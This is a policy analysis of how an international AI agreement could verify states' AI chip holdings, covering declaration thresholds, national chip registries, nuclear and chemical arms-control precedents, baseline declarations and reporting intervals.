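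Large training runs currently need thousands of specialized chips, but critics doubt that these rules can last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling computer networks in general. His argument is reasonable for the distant future, when ordinary machines might be enough for such runs.

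### Chips or data centers

An agreement could also require states to declare every data center above a power threshold, say 5 MW. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips, partly because, as MIRI argues, many data centers train no AI and the chip supply chain is narrow. In 2024 more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI, although that share has probably fallen since, and fewer than twenty factories make the chips. Some large data centers also run classified government networks, and states would resist inspections there even if the buildings contained no AI chips.

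Scher and Thiergart also think a state could hide the data centers that matter. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and hundreds of existing data centers have more power than that.

The narrow supply chain helps only with new chips. For chips already sold, the evidence so far suggests that owners are easier to identify than buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced about 78% of leading AI chips to the companies that own them, while its catalog of data centers accounts for only 15%. This exaggerates the difference because the catalog deliberately covers only large sites. Inspectors who know that a company owns 5,000 chips also still need to find out where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, with priority given to chips where a state might be cheating. They think monitoring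 data centers may be enough for domestic regulation.

### Starting with the largest sites

A low threshold could be phased in. Scher and colleagues' draft gives states 120 days to register and consolidate all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, but they suggest a staged alternative in their commentary. States would declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those with more than 10,000 within the next thirty, and smaller ones later. Verifiers could start with sites they can already find while building the capacity to handle the rest.

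However, owners of smaller sites would have more time to hide their chips. The owner of a 12,000-chip site would have forty days to move 3,000 chips elsewhere so that the site falls into a later stage. A ban on moving chips that took effect on the first day would help, as long as sales records or satellite images showed where the chips had been.

### Nuclear and chemical thresholds

The IAEA separates what a state must declare from what inspectors must be able to detect. It plans inspections using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough uranium enriched to 20% or more to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. States must declare smaller amounts too. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state can ask to exempt only about a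 kilogram of plutonium and highly enriched uranium in total.

The AI proposals tend to use one number both for what states must declare and for what inspections should detect, but they could use two. Suppose inspectors wanted to be sure of catching anyone who could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within ninety days. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, reaching that total takes about 130 H100-equivalents. States could declare everything above 16 H100-equivalents, and the verification body could plan its inspections to detect 130 missing ones.

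The Chemical Weapons Convention varies its thresholds with the danger of the chemical. Schedule 1 lists chemical weapons such as sarin and their closest precursors, and exempts only laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. Schedules 2 and 3 list chemicals with more industrial uses. For these, the amount that triggers a declaration is well below the amount that makes a plant subject to routine inspection:

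| Chemicals | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Amiton and PFIB, two highly toxic chemicals (Schedule 2) | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Other Schedule 2 chemicals, mainly precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

An AI agreement could copy this design by asking for a one-page notice for each cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and reserving full reports and regular inspections for those above a few hundred. It could also set a lower threshold for chips with fast links than for isolated ones. Schedule 2 plants must file if they exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or expect to exceed it in the next year. A similar rule for chips would prevent an owner from leaving the register by dropping to 15 H100-equivalents just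 before the filing date.

The chemical tonnages have stayed the same since the convention took effect in 1997, which is reasonable because the toxicity of a chemical like phosgene doesn't change. An AI threshold would need a faster procedure for changes. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the verification body could lower the threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

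## National registries that feed a state's declaration

Private companies own most AI chips, and a government can declare only the ones it knows about. US export rules cover chips sent abroad, but no general federal law requires companies to report the chips they buy and install at home. A state that joined an agreement would therefore need a national registry of who holds which chips and where, and laws requiring companies to report this information.

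### The nuclear model

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires each state to run a national system of accounting for its nuclear material. Plant operators measure what they hold and report to a national authority, which compiles the reports and sends them to the IAEA. Inspectors then check the state's findings, partly by taking their own measurements. Under this system, the IAEA does not have to deal with every operator separately, and the national authority can do things the IAEA cannot, such as fine a company or withdraw its license.

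In the United States, companies licensed to hold plutonium or enriched uranium must report to a central database every transfer of a gram or more. The sender and receiver both file reports, so the government can notice a mismatch before any international inspector does. In the European Union, operators report directly to the European Commission, which passes the information to the IAEA. Small countries with few data centers could share an AI registry in the same way.

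Nuclear authorities know from the start who holds plutonium, because a company needs a license to possess it. But AI chips are ordinary commercial goods, and a new registry would have to find the owners of millions of chips that manufacturers have already sold.

### Chip directories and unique identifiers

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would log their own activity, and inspectors would examine the logs of a random sample. To draw the sample, inspectors would need a "chip-owner directory" that lists every AI chip and its owner.

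The record would begin at the factory, where manufacturers make many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer. The wafer then goes to other plants for cutting and packaging. If wafers or chips disappeared on the way, the most recent holder would be responsible. When a finished chip reached its final owner, the directory would link the chip's unique identifier to that owner, who would have to report any resale or damage. If an owner claimed to have lost many chips, investigators would check the claim. Shavit would exempt individual buyers as long as they account for a small fraction of sales.

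Shavit envisions an international consortium, while Belfield would start with the United States and its allies. Manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, from fabrication to destruction. Belfield thinks a minimal registry could work with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That 2024 list is now too short because it omits xAI, which owns Colossus 2, and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Nvidia's reports would cover some of the missing chips, but they would often name a server manufacturer as the buyer rather than the data center where the chips end up.

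Making the last holder responsible gives every company in the chain a reason to vet its customers. But the rule only works if the buyer confirms each transfer. Otherwise a distributor could invent a sale to explain 500 missing chips.

A seller's records also go out of date, because even an accurate count of shipments does not show where the chips are now. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 over allegations that chips had reached China through a customer called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. He had earlier said that he "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, which Senator Elizabeth Warren disputes.

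### Following a purchase through a registry

No country runs a full registry, but the proposals suggest how one might work. Suppose a German cloud company buys 5,000 H100s. The seller and the company both report the sale, with serial numbers. The company files again when the chips enter Germany. When it installs them, it files a third report naming the building, which the data center's operator confirms. Any later move, resale or scrapping requires another filing. A law that required reports only at installation would miss chips sitting in a warehouse, and if it required them only at purchase, the government would not know where the chips went.

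The government then compares the filings with other records. Customs records show 625 eight-chip servers arriving, or 5,000 chips, which matches the sale. But the company has registered only 4,000 chips as installed and 300 as spares, so 700 are unaccounted for. At Nvidia's server power rating, 4,000 H100s draw about 5.1 MW before cooling. If the meter on the company's computers peaks at 6 MW, the extra 0.9 MW is about what 700 more chips in the same hall would draw. Storage and networking equipment could also explain it, so someone would have to inspect the site.

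These outside records have gaps. Customs forms generally group AI servers with other computers and don't list the serial numbers of the chips inside, and chips made and used in the same country never pass through customs. Cloud companies' billing records are more informative. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they already show the type of chip, the hours of use, the power draw and how the chips are connected. They would expose a company that registered 4,000 chips but rented out 4,700. But billing records don't cover machines that companies run for themselves, and nobody combines them across providers. The random audits in Belfield's plan could catch some of what these records miss.

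Penalties need to be large compared with the value of the chips. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule based partly on the Defense Production Act, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Under that act, someone who willfully fails to report faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is about a third of the 2025 price of one H100. A fine for each unreported chip would be a stronger deterrent, and so would having governments stop companies that break the rules from accumulating advanced chips, which Belfield suggests.

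### Reporting rules so far

Governments have tried several narrower rules:

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 100 Gbit/s | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Clusters of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, with links of 300 Gbit/s or faster | Never made final |
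| EU data center energy reporting | 500 kW of installed computing equipment | In force |
| US draft rule on chip exports, 2026 | Simpler review up to 1,000 GB300 chips, stricter review above | Withdrawn in March 2026 |
| US Chip Security Act | Exported chips covered by the act | Under negotiation in Congress |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes the 2023 order as proof that governments can administer compute reporting, but notes that nobody tested the reports against a company that wanted to deceive. The order's high threshold also meant that it affected very few companies, so it can't show how a government would handle thousands of filings.

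The 2024 proposal would have turned the order into a regular system in which companies reported every quarter and included their plans for the next six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Advance notice would help a government prepare for new sites. But the proposal set a higher networking requirement than the order, which would have excluded some clusters that the order covered. FR Tracker, a website that follows federal regulations, still listed the rule as a proposal in 2026.

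The 2026 draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to almost every country. The trade publication Capacity's *Washington* (2026) describes a fairly simple review for purchases of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 2,500 H100-equivalents. Buyers of more than that would have needed clearance before applying for a license, and might have had to describe their business models and admit US officials to their data centers. For purchases above 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would also have had to give security assurances, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13. A former official told Reuters reporter Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

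The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted. One option is a location signal. If a chip answers a message from a known server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than about 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. That can rule out some countries but doesn't identify a building. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia staff had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

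Another option in the bill is closer to a registry. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. The Commerce Department could choose another method, though, and never compile an inventory. Rehman also objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled visit. The bill became part of the negotiations over the annual defense bill, with a final text due in December 2026.

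None of the three main AI safety bills before Congress appears to require a chip inventory. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register with a new Commerce Department official, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), but they would register as companies and not list their hardware. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

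The SAFE AI Act could still lead to some compute reporting. Hashim and colleagues write that it would let a federal AI center limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one of those inputs, and the center could hardly enforce a limit on it without asking developers how much they use. Companies that own chips but develop no models might not be covered. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that the AI safety laws in California and New York apply only to model developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

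### What energy and computing statistics contain

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires annual reports from data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, enough for about 390 H100s. Operators report the site's location, owner, operator, floor area, power capacity, and electricity and water use, but not how many AI chips it has. The register in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would list chips but not power or owners, so the two sets of records could complement each other at larger sites. A cluster just above the draft's threshold of 16 H100s needs only about 20 kW and would not appear in the EU's records. The directive also exempts data centers used exclusively for defense or civil protection.

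China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes national totals. In 2025 it put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Other states could compare such a total with China's declaration, although nobody outside the government can check it site by site. If China later declared only 500,000 H100-equivalents, they could ask what had happened to the rest.

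Export-control records come closest to a chip list, because license applications name the buyer, the product and the quantity. The records cover only exported chips that need a license. American records could help check other countries' declarations but would miss most of the chips in the United States, which has more AI computing capacity than any other country.

A national registry is also much more useful for exposing a dishonest company than a dishonest government. A state could leave its military data centers out of its own registry, or order a company to file false entries. The IAEA faces the same problem with nuclear material, so it takes its own measurements instead of relying only on the state's accounts.

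### Passing company data to an international body

Existing confidentiality rules would make it hard for a state to use registry data in its declaration. The EU treats each data center's energy figures as confidential and publishes only totals. US export law protects the information in license applications unless the Commerce Secretary finds that its release is in the national interest. Under the Defense Production Act, the president may disclose confidential company data only after finding that withholding it would harm national defense. The US government could perhaps use these exceptions for a single transfer, but they are a poor basis for routine reports to a foreign body.

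Chemical arms control offers a better precedent. American chemical companies already file declarations with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that also licenses chip exports. The US government sends the required information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A 1998 law allows officials to share company data with the organization, exempts the data from public records requests and makes unauthorized disclosure a crime. Congress could pass a similar law for AI chips. Without one, companies could challenge the data transfers in court and delay the country's first declaration.

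### Cost, trade secrets and surveillance

The cost of a registry depends mostly on how many owners have to file. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Shavit says the buyers are mainly data center operators, who can track their own equipment well. This argument is convincing for large companies, which need serial numbers for warranties and insurance anyway, but less so for a university with three servers and no staff to handle the paperwork.

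Trade secrets could be a bigger political obstacle. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Critics raised a similar objection to the 2026 export draft. According to Fudan University, buyers would have had to disclose their business models, their tenants and the design of their AI models. A hardware registry needs little of this beyond the tenants' names, which the government could store separately and release only during an investigation. But a central list of every large cluster would be valuable to foreign spies, and a promise of confidentiality wouldn't protect it from hackers. In 2015 the US government admitted that intruders had stolen the personal records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

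A registry would also give governments more power over the companies and people listed in it. Officials could use it to pressure a company they disliked, or extend it from owners to everyone who rents computing time. Exempting small owners and recording only hardware, not what people compute, would reduce that danger, though a later government could change both rules.

Fudan University's article also objects to surveillance by a foreign power. It argues that if US officials could inspect data centers in Europe and Southeast Asia, those sites would become something like American "enclaves". The nuclear system partly avoids this problem because each state keeps its own accounts and admits inspectors from an international agency under an agreement it has signed. Chinese companies that hold smuggled Nvidia chips would still have reason to worry about reporting serial numbers, because the United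 States could use them to trace the smugglers.

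## The first declaration and why early ones have been incomplete

Suppose a state owns 100,000 AI chips when an agreement takes effect but declares only 90,000. Over the next year it buys 20,000 and scraps 5,000, and it reports both changes accurately. Its book inventory is now 105,000, which matches the number of chips inspectors count at the declared sites. The 10,000 chips that the state left out were never in the books, so no later count can show them as missing.

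Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, verifiers would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

Plutonium left out of a declaration stays usable for thousands of years, whereas Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years. A hidden stock of chips would therefore slowly wear out if the state could not replace them, though three years is more than enough time for a forbidden training run.

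### Four first declarations

In 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any material it could use in nuclear weapons. Iraq declared chemical weapons and missiles, but denied having biological weapons and said its only bomb-usable nuclear material was already under IAEA safeguards.

In June, inspectors acting on intelligence tips went to a military site near Fallujah. Guards fired into the air while the inspectors photographed trucks driving off with calutrons, large machines that enrich uranium with magnets. Iraq admitted to a secret enrichment program the next month. In August the Security Council passed Resolution 707, which demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" and unrestricted access for inspectors. Inspectors kept finding gaps in the declarations Iraq then submitted. Iraq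 did not admit that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents until 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan.

Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept poor records. When it later told inspectors about the destruction, they could not confirm how much it had destroyed. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Inspectors had more success with Scud missiles because they knew the Soviet Union had supplied 819, and they eventually accounted for all but two.

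In its first report to the IAEA, in 1992, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium. It said it had extracted all of this in 1990, in one batch, from damaged reactor fuel. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the laboratory's equipment and sent the dust for analysis. Some of the plutonium in spent fuel decays into americium at a known rate, and extraction removes the americium that has built up. The amount of americium in a sample therefore shows how long ago the extraction took place. The samples indicated three batches, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

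This proved the declaration wrong but did not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. American satellite images showed two apparent waste sites where inspectors might have found out, but North Korea refused them access and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. US intelligence agencies thought North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

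South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material in October. It did not mention that it had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart. The IAEA had to judge whether the highly enriched uranium on the list was all that a pilot plant near Pretoria had ever made. At first, the figures for uranium-235 entering and leaving the plant did not match.

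President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's bombs in March 1993, and later that year the IAEA concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declared amount. Inspectors had reconstructed the output from the plant's daily operating records, which covered more than a decade and showed a long stoppage after an accident in 1979. Officials had destroyed much of the paperwork on the bombs, but the production records had survived, and South Africa let inspectors visit sites it had not declared.

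When Libya gave up its chemical weapons in 2004, it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas and some 1,400 tonnes of ingredients, and it crushed more than 3,500 empty bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons checked the declaration and monitored the stockpile for seven years without finding anything else. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported more mustard gas and several hundred munitions, mostly artillery shells. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012. Routine inspections at declared sites would probably never have uncovered it.

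### Concealment, poor records and unclear rules

Iraq and North Korea concealed what they had. Libya probably did too, since a government is unlikely to forget hundreds of chemical shells.

Poor records can produce the same kind of gap without any intent to deceive. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published an account of all the plutonium the government had made or acquired since 1944, about 111 tonnes. Some 2.8 tonnes of it appeared in the records but not in physical measurements, even though the US had every reason to keep careful accounts. Most of the difference was probably measurement error and material stuck in pipes. But it equals 350 of the IAEA's 8 kg significant quantities, and if another state had reported the same figures, its rivals would have suspected a secret arsenal.

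South Africa's case shows that rules can fail to require information inspectors need. Its safeguards agreement required it to list its nuclear material, and it had dismantled its bombs before joining the treaty, so it broke no rule by not mentioning them. But the IAEA could not judge whether the list was complete without knowing what the material had been for.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a declaration is incomplete because of concealment, poor records or unclear rules. Syria's 2013 chemical declaration, which was amended many times, is an example. Each cause needs a different remedy. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have to find what a state conceals, letting states correct mistakes helps with poor records, and negotiators can fix unclear rules before any state files its declaration.

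The rules for AI chips are most likely to miss chips that are not yet in a data center. Chipmakers often deliver to companies that assemble servers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that installation can take weeks or months after the hardware arrives. World computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, about 15% of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the last two months. If chips take two months to reach a working data center, a baseline that covered only data centers would miss about that share of the world's stock, even if no one hid a chip. The rules therefore need to make assemblers, shippers and warehouses report too.

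### How much of the world's stock is traceable

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to divide the world's leading AI chips by owner:

| Owner | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese owners, as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google with about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world total, which puts that total at about 20 million.

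The number of physical chips can be very different from the number of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 148,000 of its older A100 chips in early 2022, equivalent to 47,000 H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes with Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s. A missing stock of 200,000 H100-equivalents could therefore be about 630,000 A100s or 80,000 recent TPUs. States would need to declare chips by model and let the verification body do the conversion.

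Declarations need a fixed rule for converting chips to H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds and uses 16-bit speed only for chips that can't do 8-bit calculations. The two methods give the same result for most chips but could differ by a factor of two for the others.

Most of the 3.36 million under "other owners" are not hidden. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and research laboratories as important owners outside the biggest companies. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller clouds, has 850 MW of active data center capacity, enough for between 500,000 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents depending on the age of its chips. Writing to a few dozen companies like this would probably account for much of the category.

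More chips have a known owner than a known location, but the gap has narrowed quickly. The 15% figure for chips in publicly cataloged facilities dates from the launch of Epoch AI's catalog, when 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten apply it to the later total of 20.2 million, of which 2.5 million is only 12%. By September 2026 the catalog had grown to 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Inspectors could begin a baseline check with those 86 sites.

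Outside estimates are weakest for China. The 1.12 million H100-equivalents above leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI now estimates separately. A newer Epoch AI estimate from customs records puts about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 in China, including Chinese-made chips. Ten percent of 20.2 million would be about 2 million. The Chinese government's figure for 2025 was equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. These numbers come from different dates and methods, so the differences don't prove that China is hiding anything. But if China declared 1.2 million, nobody could use public data to rule out a true figure of 2 million.

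### Calculating the unexplained stock

A verification body could check all the baselines together with a subtraction:

unexplained stock = chips ever produced − chips declared − documented retirements

The result is an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden, provided the production figure is right. Suppose the world has produced 20.2 million H100-equivalents, states declare 19.2 million, and owners can document that they scrapped 0.5 million. That leaves 0.5 million unexplained. The answer changes greatly with small errors in the production figure:

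| True production | Unexplained stock |
|---|---|
| 20.2 million | 0.5 million |
| 1% higher (20.4 million) | 0.7 million |
| 10% higher (22.2 million) | 2.5 million |
| 5% lower (19.2 million) | −0.5 million |

The negative result in the last row can't be correct, since states can't hold more chips than factories have made. The verification body would conclude that its production estimate was too low or that some states had declared chips they didn't have.

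An error of 1% is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two sites of 100,000 each. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in the world in September 2024, Colossus 1, was that size. A state running 100,000 H100s at half their rated speed would need less than six hours to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

Public estimates are far less accurate than 1%. The 90% confidence intervals for individual estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly span a factor of about two. Some of the errors cancel out when Epoch AI adds many estimates together, but errors from shared assumptions don't. If the assumed price of a chip is too high, for instance, the estimated number sold will be too low in every quarter that uses that price.

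The estimates also omit unsold stock and chips from smaller designers and earlier years. Epoch AI covers only the five largest designers, with data starting in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It doesn't subtract retired chips, which it expects to have only a small effect on the total. That is reasonable for studying the AI industry, but even 2%, or 400,000 H100-equivalents, matters for a baseline, because a state could claim to have scrapped that many before anyone required proof. Inspectors in Iraq could neither accept nor refute claims of this kind.

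Koopmanschap and Barten make a version of this calculation with the public figures. They expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million without a named owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat that as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since it would allow a secret site bigger than any known one. The largest data center operating at the end of May 2026 had about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images would probably reveal a site bigger than that, but a hundred sites of 10,000 would have the same total computing power as a single site of a million and be much harder to find.

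Manufacturers' sales records could make the calculation much more precise. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, and a list of serial numbers would show which chips are missing as well as how many. The verification body could then ask the last known buyer about each missing chip.

### The 120-day deadline

The 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow is long by the standards of arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a new member 30 days to file its first declaration. Under a standard safeguards agreement, the first report to the IAEA is due within 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. But governments already know where their chemical weapons and nuclear plants are. To declare its chips, a government without a national chip registry would first have to find thousands of private owners.

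The draft also requires states to register their clusters and move the chips into monitored facilities during the same 120 days. A chip that leaves one building before the count there and reaches another after that building's count will not appear on either list. Inspectors could also count a chip twice. One remedy would be for each owner to report where every chip was on the day the agreement took effect, and then log each move.

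A common reference date would also prevent confusion over new production. If sales continued at the recent pace, the world's computing capacity would grow by more than a third in 120 days, adding about 7 million H100-equivalents to a stock of 20.2 million. Without a common date, a state that counted in the first week and one that counted in the last would be reporting at quite different levels of global stock, and the subtraction above would be meaningless.

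A longer deadline would help honest states find their chips, but it would also give dishonest states more time to hide theirs. Scher and colleagues' alternative of declaring the largest sites within ten days is a sensible compromise. Starting the national registry before the agreement takes effect would be more effective, because states could then spend the 120 days checking an existing list.

### Correction periods and amnesties

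Some first declarations will contain honest mistakes, whatever the deadline. If every mistake counts as a violation, a state that discovers 3,000 forgotten chips has a reason not to report them. A correction period of, say, 90 days after filing would let the state add them without penalty.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar rule for training runs. A state that discovers a run above the limits in its territory must report it to the verification body and halt it, and the run can resume only with approval. The aim is to stop the activity, and a state that reports its own companies has less to fear than one whose companies are caught by rivals. The same approach could work for chips that a state finds after its first declaration.

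South Africa is an encouraging precedent. It revealed its bombs 17 months after its first report, and the IAEA responded by requesting and getting more access. Libya's new government likewise reported its predecessor's hidden weapons and let inspectors oversee their destruction. In both cases leaders had already decided to give up the weapons, so these examples are weak evidence of how a reluctant government would use a correction period.

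Iraq's weapons declarations show how a government could abuse a period for correcting errors without penalty. Iraq revised its declarations after inspectors or defectors had exposed something, and often admitted little more than inspectors already knew. Under a chip agreement, a state could similarly declare too few chips, wait to see what other states discovered, and correct only that part. Negotiators could reduce this risk by waiving the penalty only if the state made the correction before anyone else asked about the chips. Other states would then have a reason to hold back their intelligence until the correction period ended.

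Companies would need a separate amnesty. A Chinese firm with smuggled Nvidia chips might leave them off the register for fear of US investigators, even if the Chinese government wanted a complete list. A promise not to use declarations as evidence of earlier export violations would remove that fear. It would also let smugglers go free, which American legislators would probably dislike. But for an agreement meant to stop dangerous training runs, finding the chips matters more than punishing whoever sold them. To avoid encouraging new smuggling, the amnesty should end on a fixed date and cover only chips that the owner registers.

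### Saving sales records before an agreement exists

South Africa could support its declaration because it had kept years of production records, and the Soviet sales figures let inspectors account for nearly all of Iraq's Scuds. For AI chips, the equivalent records are held by chip designers, packaging plants, server assemblers, resellers and cloud companies. Some of these records may be lost before there is a treaty. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years, so exporters can start discarding records of 2022 sales in 2027. Records can also be lost when firms go bankrupt, merge or replace their computer systems.

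Governments could require companies to keep these records now, without waiting for other countries to agree. The useful records are each chip's serial number, model, date of sale, buyer and delivery address, and proof of destruction if it has been destroyed. The rule would have to cover assemblers and resellers as well as Nvidia. Storing the records costs very little, and a government wouldn't need to see any of them until an agreement took effect.

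Rival states might suspect a company of altering old records to help its government hide chips. Companies could address that suspicion with a method that Philippe and colleagues designed for North Korea's nuclear sites. Each quarter, a chipmaker would publish a hash of its sales list, a short code that would no longer match the list if the company later deleted 5,000 chips from it. The chipmaker could still publish the hash of a false list, but it would have to falsify the list years before an agreement, without knowing what the agreement would require or which buyers had kept their own records.

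## Updates, transfer notices and early notice of construction

A baseline declaration starts to go out of date with the next delivery of chips. To keep it current, the state reports each change and the verification body maintains a running total:

book inventory = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − certified destruction

If a state declares 500,000 chips, then receives 80,000, ships 20,000 abroad and destroys 5,000 under supervision before the next count, its book inventory is 555,000. If inspectors count 552,800, then 2,200 chips are unexplained, or 0.4% of the book inventory.

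Someone has to trace the missing 2,200 chips, because chips can be counted, whereas a similar gap at a plant that processes plutonium might be due to measurement error. If the missing chips were H100s running at half their rated speed, they could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in about 11 days.

A national total can balance even when the entries behind it are wrong, such as when someone has replaced 1,000 new chips with 1,000 old ones. The verification body should therefore apply the equation separately to each chip model and each site. A domestic move then appears twice, as a shipment from one site and a receipt at another. The records should also include an entry for chips in transit on the day of the count.

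In the nuclear system, the IAEA and the state each keep records of the state's nuclear material. The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement* (2017) is a template for the detailed rules that the agency agrees with each state. Twice a year, the agency sends its figure for the book inventory to the state, which has 30 days to object. A chip registry could do the same at little expense, and this would catch many clerical errors before inspectors arrived.

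### How often to report

Scher and colleagues would require a new register every 90 days. That is more frequent than the full reports in two US–Russian nuclear arms treaties, START I and its successor New START, but those treaties also required notices of individual changes:

| System | Full report | Individual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Every 90 days | 14 days before any transfer |
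| IAEA safeguards | After each physical inventory | Within 30 days after the end of the month |
| START I | Every six months | Within five days |
| New START | Every six months | Notices of changes in status and location |
| US program for approved data centers | Every six months | In a log the operator keeps |

The last row describes an existing practice for AI chips. The United States lets certain approved data centers abroad import controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The paper suggests extending this record-keeping to other buyers and having inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips.

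At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, a six-month-old register would omit 38% of the current stock, a 90-day-old one 21%, and a month-old one 8%. Growth would presumably slow under an agreement that limited chip production, so updates every 90 days might then be enough.

However, no realistic reporting interval would be short enough to catch a state that moved chips between reports. Ten thousand H100s running at half speed need only 2.3 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A state could remove them the day after filing and return them before the next register was due. Requiring notice of each move makes this risky, because inspectors who arrive unannounced can compare the chips on site with the latest notices as well as the last register.

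The United States and Russia used such a system under New START. They exchanged their first data within 45 days of the treaty taking effect in 2011, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. After that, they sent notices in standard formats, which the US Department of Defense has published. Each notice had a code containing the year and a number, which made it easy to refer to later. By early 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notices, or about six a day.

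### Whether the transfer rule is workable

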